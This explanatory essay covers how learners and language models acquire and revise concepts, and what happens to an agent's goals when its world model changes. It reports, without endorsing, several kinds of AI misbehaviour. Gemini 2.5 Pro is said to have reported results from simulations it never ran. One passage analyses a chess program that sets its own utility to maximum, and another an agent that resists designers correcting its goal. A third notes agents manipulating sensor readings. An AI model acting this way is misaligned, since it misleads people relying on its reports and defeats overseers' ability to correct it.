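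A learner who conditionalized over a fixed hypothesis space would reach the same credences whichever batch of evidence came first. The participants didn't, apparently because their first batch gave them different building blocks for the second. A program that works like this gets its arithmetic and its terms for stripes and spots from a programmer, but the piece "length × stripes" comes from its own history. If it stores a bad piece early, the right rule becomes harder to find.

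### Concepts that nobody typed in

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its programmers choose how the units connect, how to cut the text into pieces and how to measure errors. Training then adjusts the weights. Nobody writes a variable called "jade", so if some pattern of activity inside the network corresponds to jade, researchers have to discover it by experiment. Much of the information in the trained network comes from the people who wrote the texts.

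Nobody programs such a network to conditionalize either, so whether it reasons like a Bayesian is an open question for experiments. One test uses a condition much like the one the juror's credences met. Suppose a model has seen some coin tosses, whose order doesn't matter, and gives heads 0.6 on the next toss. If it would move to 0.65 after another head, it should move to 0.525 after a tail, because 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.525 = 0.6. *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 paper on stabilizing language models' beliefs, says that researchers in 2024 found that the models of the time violated this condition. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reported that larger and more capable models changed their credences more consistently with the theorem.

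In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins, told models exactly how probable each test result was for each family, and asked for updated credences. Models did badly when they had to answer at once, but several of the same models came very close to the correct answers when they could reason step by step.

In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, recognised that it needed to run a simulation. Without the tools to do so, it sometimes reported results from simulations it hadn't run. With access to a programming environment, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

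The researchers also looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. They asked models for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above various thresholds. Answers from separate conversations often allowed a Dutch book. When the model gave all its answers in one conversation, the share of cases with a Dutch book fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for a smaller Google model, Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations don't share a lasting representation. If so, it may be a mistake to assume that the model has a single credence in a proposition.

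The researchers supplied the hypotheses in those tests, but in a game of twenty questions about animals the model had to propose its own. After each answer it dropped some candidates, added others, and judged every candidate against all the answers so far. The researchers call this a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating. It resembles the food inspector thinking of contaminated strips and going back over her old results. One version of Gemma 4, reasoning step by step, stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements of the evidence for up to ten questions. So a language model can combine Bayesian updating with a changing list of hypotheses, although it presumably had concepts such as "otter" before the game began.

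### Telling a model that a word has changed

A user can also try to change what a word means to a model. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a language model to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". They then gave it an unfinished sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___" and measured the probability of each word. They used 30 words, which make 870 ordered pairs.

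On average across the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 per cent and cut that of the usual word from 18 to 2 per cent. But a single ordinary sentence after the instruction could undo this. When a sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" followed the instruction that "letter" means "mouse", the model again gave "mouse" a higher probability than "letter". The odd sentence "The letter eats crumbs" left the new usage in place, since it agreed with the instruction. Without the instruction, that odd sentence had almost no effect.

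The model therefore doesn't treat a definition as fixed, whether it comes from its training or from the user. But this falls short of rational revision, because the model adopted the new usage on request and dropped it after one sentence that nobody had offered as a correction. A person who had agreed to call mice "letters" would probably assume the sentence was a mistake.

The test was also limited to one fairly small model, which had to answer without reasoning first, and it measured only which word the model would produce. Goworek and Dubossarsky point out that a model could change its choice of words without changing its interpretation of them. They mention separate work from 2026 in which prompts designed to mislead a model repeatedly substituted one word for another, which shifted how the model represented the word internally.

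### What ties a symbol to the world

Changing a word is different from changing the internal symbol behind it. A child can learn the word "apple" from a few examples, probably because she already groups apples together. Something in her mind stood for apples before she learned the word, and an agent that never talked to anyone could also have such a symbol. What makes that symbol stand for apples?

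Philosophers have given two main kinds of explanation for how concepts get their meanings. On Fodor's causal account, as Rule and Piantadosi explain it, the concept of a dog represents dogs because dogs, or pictures and sounds of them, bring it to mind. Kim Sterelny and others explain meaning by the role a concept plays in reasoning. On this view, a student acquires the concept of mass by learning how mass relates to force, acceleration and energy.

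The jellybean program is a problem for an answer based only on roles, because its symbols have the same roles whether it is about bags or diseases. Something outside the program has to determine which it is about. The same point limits Rule and Piantadosi's argument about expressive power. A computer that can run every possible program can run one that sorts stones by density, but it isn't sorting stones until someone or something connects it to actual stones.

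The connection between a symbol and what it refers to doesn't have to come from the programmer. Indigo buntings migrate by the stars, and they have to learn the night sky by watching it. The psychologist Susan Carey uses them as an example of an animal that learns a new representation. Others reply that the bird may be born with a placeholder for the north star and learn only where the star is. Either way, evolution supplied the mechanism, but which star it picks out depends on the sky. An engineer could similarly give a robot a symbol for "the point that the sky turns around" and leave the robot to find that point.

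If the people who label messages for the mail filter gradually start marking newsletters as spam, and the office retrains the program on their labels, its variable starts to track a different set of messages, even though no programmer has changed the code. A language model trained only on text has a less direct link to the world. People saw green stones and wrote about jade, and the model learned from what they wrote. On a causal theory, its symbol may refer to jade through those people, much as Burge's patient refers to arthritis through his doctor.

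None of these learners has to take its meanings from a programmer, but some of them can't detect when one of their symbols has come to stand for the wrong thing. A bunting raised in a planetarium under a false map of the stars can be disoriented for life. The mail filter has only the labels it receives. A learner that could compare the star it navigates by with a compass, or its labels with what people do with their mail, would at least have evidence of such an error.

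## What happens to an agent's goals when its concepts change?

A bunting that follows a false map of the stars flies to the wrong place, so a symbol that stands for the wrong thing can spoil actions as well as beliefs. To cover action, Bayesian models of a rational agent add a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent should then choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

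EU(a) = sum of Cr(o | a) × U(o), over every outcome o

The outcomes are described in the agent's own concepts, so if the concepts change, the function may no longer say what the agent wants.

Suppose a collector has never distinguished jadeite from nephrite, and assigns a utility of 10 to owning a jade bowl and 0 to owning a quartz bowl. Then he learns that jade is two minerals. One dealer offers him a nephrite bowl. Another offers, at the same price, a sealed box that holds a jadeite bowl with probability 0.7 and a quartz bowl otherwise. His old utility function has no entry for either mineral. If he assigns 10 to both minerals, the nephrite bowl is worth 10 and the box 7, so he should take the bowl. If he decides that he wanted jadeite all along, the nephrite bowl is worth 0 and he should take the box. He could know everything about the chemistry of both minerals and still not know which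 utility function is right.

The usual theory of expected utility doesn't settle what happens to an agent's utilities when its concepts change. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends the theory to cover such changes. Outcomes that the change doesn't affect keep their utilities, except that the agent may rescale them all together. If the agent is otherwise orthodox, the utility of a coarse outcome is also the average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it divides into, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a collector gives a jade bowl a utility of 10, then learns to distinguish jadeite from nephrite, and half of all jade bowls are nephrite. The two new utilities must average 10, so both could be 10, or jadeite could be 20 and nephrite 0. Dietrich doubts that real agents meet even this condition, because they would have to value the coarse outcome as if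 they had already thought of the finer ones.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the collector's predicament an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology here is the set of states or objects in its model of the world. De Blanc's example is an agent with a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms.

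The programmers could avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the region itself. A reading is only a proxy for the region's temperature, and the agent might find a way to manipulate the reading.

He proposes a translation instead. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states, in which each action leads from one state to another with some probability and each state produces sensor readings with some probability. A map φ assigns to each state t of the new model a probability distribution over the states s of the old one. The new utilities are then

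U_new(t) = sum of φ(s | t) × U_old(s), over every old state s

To find φ, a program searches for two maps at once, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. It tests a pair of maps like this:

1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

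The program does the same in the opposite direction and also compares the predicted sensor readings. It then adds up the mismatches, measuring each with the formula that Williamson's method uses for the distance between two sets of credences.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result, which the table shows. The last column shows the result of applying his map to a goal he didn't consider, standing on the second square from the left.

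| New square | Old square, according to φ | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would say. This case is easy because the right end has its own sensor reading, which is the same in both models. The other goal is harder. The map gives the middle square a utility of 0.5, as if standing there were a fair gamble on standing on old square 2, but no hidden fact determines which old square the middle one really was. Using 0.5 is a sensible compromise, though it amounts to deciding what the agent will now want.

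Under this method, the collector would probably value both minerals at 10, since each is more like his old idea of jade than like quartz. His reasons for wanting jade wouldn't matter, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models or an agent that gets new sensors. He hoped others would improve on it, perhaps by studying how people reinterpret their own values.

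### Does growing understanding change every goal?

De Blanc assumed that a goal could survive a change of model if someone found a good map. McFadzean (2025), in *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, argues that an agent able to improve its own models can't count on this. The paper, which lists the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A goal is a finite expression, such as "cure cancer", and it gives no value to any outcome until the agent interprets it through a model of the world.
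2. Models can predict equally well and still divide up the world differently.
3. So the same expression can assign different values under equally good models.
4. A reflective agent keeps revising its models, and its interpretation of the goal may keep changing even after its predictions settle down.
5. So intelligence, accuracy and reflection don't guarantee a fixed final goal.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. Suppose one model numbers the corridor's squares from the left and another numbers them from the right. The models differ, but a simple translation gives the right end a utility of 1 in both. McFadzean would have to show that the differences between good models usually affect what the goal is about.

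The conclusion is also limited, because McFadzean concedes that a goal can stay fixed if the agent has more than predictive skill, such as an external anchor for what its words refer to. A companion essay, *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), goes further and concludes that goals can't be stable, although constraints on how agents reinterpret them can be. Its example is someone who set out to cure cancer in 1950. According to the essay, people then treated cancer as a single disease, and biologists have since found that it is hundreds of diseases, so the meaning of the goal had to change.

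Much of this looks like a change of plan. A doctor who in 1950 wanted nobody to die of cancer can want the same today, even though she has learned that this will take many treatments. Chalmers's method of asking about described cases helps here. If someone had described the separate diseases to her in 1950, she would surely have said that she wanted to cure them all. But modern screening also finds tumours that would never have harmed the patient. If someone had asked her whether curing cancer included treating those, she might have had no answer. If so, she has to decide what her goal will be.

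Critics drawing on semiotics, the theory of signs, make a related argument against the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) puts forward this thesis, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent could want almost anything, even just to count grains of sand. The critics reply that a goal is a sign, and that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. When an agent learns more, those relations change, so its goal changes too. For example, a simple program hunts for yellow cheese in a video-game maze. A far more intelligent program would know that the cheese is a digital object in a game that somebody made, and the critics conclude that its goal would be different and more complex.

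But both programs could succeed in exactly the same situations, namely when they reach the cheese. A utility function records only how much an agent wants each outcome, so in that sense their goals could be the same. And if every new association changed a sign's meaning, as the argument implies, nobody could learn anything about cheese without changing what they meant by "cheese", and changing a belief would be no different from changing what a word means. The critics make a stronger point when they say that a program trained on human language is likely to form its goals from human concepts. But that claim is about which agents people will probably build, while Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible.

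### Reasons to keep a goal

Bostrom also argues that an agent usually has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it. In a footnote that cites de Blanc, he adds that an agent with a new ontology might rewrite its goal in the new terms. He seems to regard this as keeping the goal, whereas McFadzean would call it a new interpretation. Bostrom doesn't explain how the agent could tell whether the rewritten goal was faithful to the original.

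*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines agents that can edit their own utility functions. In its example, a chess program discovers a command that sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens. If the program judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it should enter the command. If it judges the future by its present function and foresees the effects of the change, it shouldn't, because afterwards it would no longer try to win. The paper proves that an agent of this second kind makes only harmless changes to itself. It also notes a drawback, that such an agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen goal.

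The theorem doesn't cover a change of concepts. In the model, utility depends on the sequence of the agent's actions and sensor readings, and the agent never has to redescribe these.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has. A critic replied in a discussion of the paper that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

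The critic is right about any agent that judges the future by its present goals, as the cautious chess program does. But Marian might not care whether she fails at a goal she will have given up, and it is hard to show that her indifference is irrational without assuming that she ought to care. So Bostrom's reason applies to many agents but perhaps not to all.

Both sides assume that Marian knows what keeping her goal would involve. Suppose she presses the button, and overnight she starts to use "blue" only for dark shades and "cyan" for light ones. She will now buy dark paint if the button preserved the sentence "paint the wall blue", but she may still buy light paint if it preserved the range of shades she had in mind.

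She can avoid the problem by tying the goal to a sample, such as a paint chip in her pocket, which is the kind of external anchor McFadzean allows. The collector could do the same by deciding that he wants the mineral his grandmother's bowls are made of. If the bowls are all nephrite, a mineralogist can tell him which mineral he wants. If some are nephrite and some are jadeite, the bowls don't determine which one he wants.

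He could also treat his own goals as uncertain. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Suppose the collector has a credence of 0.6 that he wants either kind of jade and 0.4 that he wants only jadeite, with the same utilities as before. The nephrite bowl is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the box is still worth 7, so he should take the box. This makes sense if there is a fact about what he wants that he could discover by, say, living with both bowls for a month. If there isn't, he is only choosing how to weigh two possible goals.

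### When a translation is sure to exist

For some concepts, an agent can be sure of a translation before it knows what the new model will be. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two Bayesian agents who observe the same two parts of the world, X1 and X2, but explain them with different latent variables, quantities that a model uses but that nobody observes directly. Call the first agent's latent variable A and the second's B. The theorem uses three conditions:

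- **Agreement:** both agents give the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2.
- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent given A in the first agent's model, and independent given B in the second's.
- **Redundancy:** X1 alone is enough to work out A, and so is X2 alone.

Given agreement and mediation, redundancy is necessary and sufficient for the first agent to guarantee that A is a function of B, whatever B turns out to be. Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latent" for a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

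The "if" part holds because X1 and X2 both carry the information about A, and B has to account for everything they share, so B must contain that information too. For the "only if" part, suppose the second agent uses X1 as its latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since X1 and X2 are independent given X1. For A to be a function of B in this case, A must be computable from X1. The same argument applies to X2.

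Temperature is one of their examples, and it applies to de Blanc's agent. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any reasonably large region gives almost exactly the temperature of the whole, and the detailed states of two well-separated regions are nearly independent given that temperature. So if the quantum model makes the same predictions about the two regions and explains what they have in common, temperature is approximately a function f of B, whatever the new model uses in place of temperature. The agent can then keep its goal by setting U_new(B) = U_old(f(B)), even if the new model does not include atoms.

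The result also holds approximately, with bounded error. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. They can almost always predict the majority side in one batch from the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. It follows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in a batch.

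The conditions exclude many of the changes that worry critics. The collector thought that jade was a single mineral whose density happened to vary from piece to piece. If he cut two chips from a jade bowl, he would think that measuring the density of one could not help him predict the density of the other. A mineralogist would expect the densities to match, because jadeite is denser than nephrite and both chips come from the same stone. The two models make different predictions, so the agreement condition fails.

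New scientific theories also tend to make new predictions. Wentworth and Lorell apply their theorem to the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. If mass is a natural latent for slow-moving bodies, a physicist can carry the concept over from Newton's theory to Einstein's at low speeds, where rest mass and relativistic mass are almost equal. An agent with a goal about the mass of fast electrons would still have to choose between the two kinds of mass.

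Not every concept qualifies, because an exact natural latent exists only when X1 and X2 each determine some common value and are independent given that value. Temperature comes close, but nobody has shown that health or fairness does. The agents must also divide their observations into X1 and X2 in the same way, and a committed follower of Kuhn would dispute that they do. The theorem also shows that the function f exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

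The proof also assigns joint probabilities to A and B, although they belong to different agents' models. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* acknowledges that some people may find this suspect. It suggests replacing the probabilities with the lengths of the shortest programs that generate particular values of the variables, and reports that the proof then works in almost the same way.
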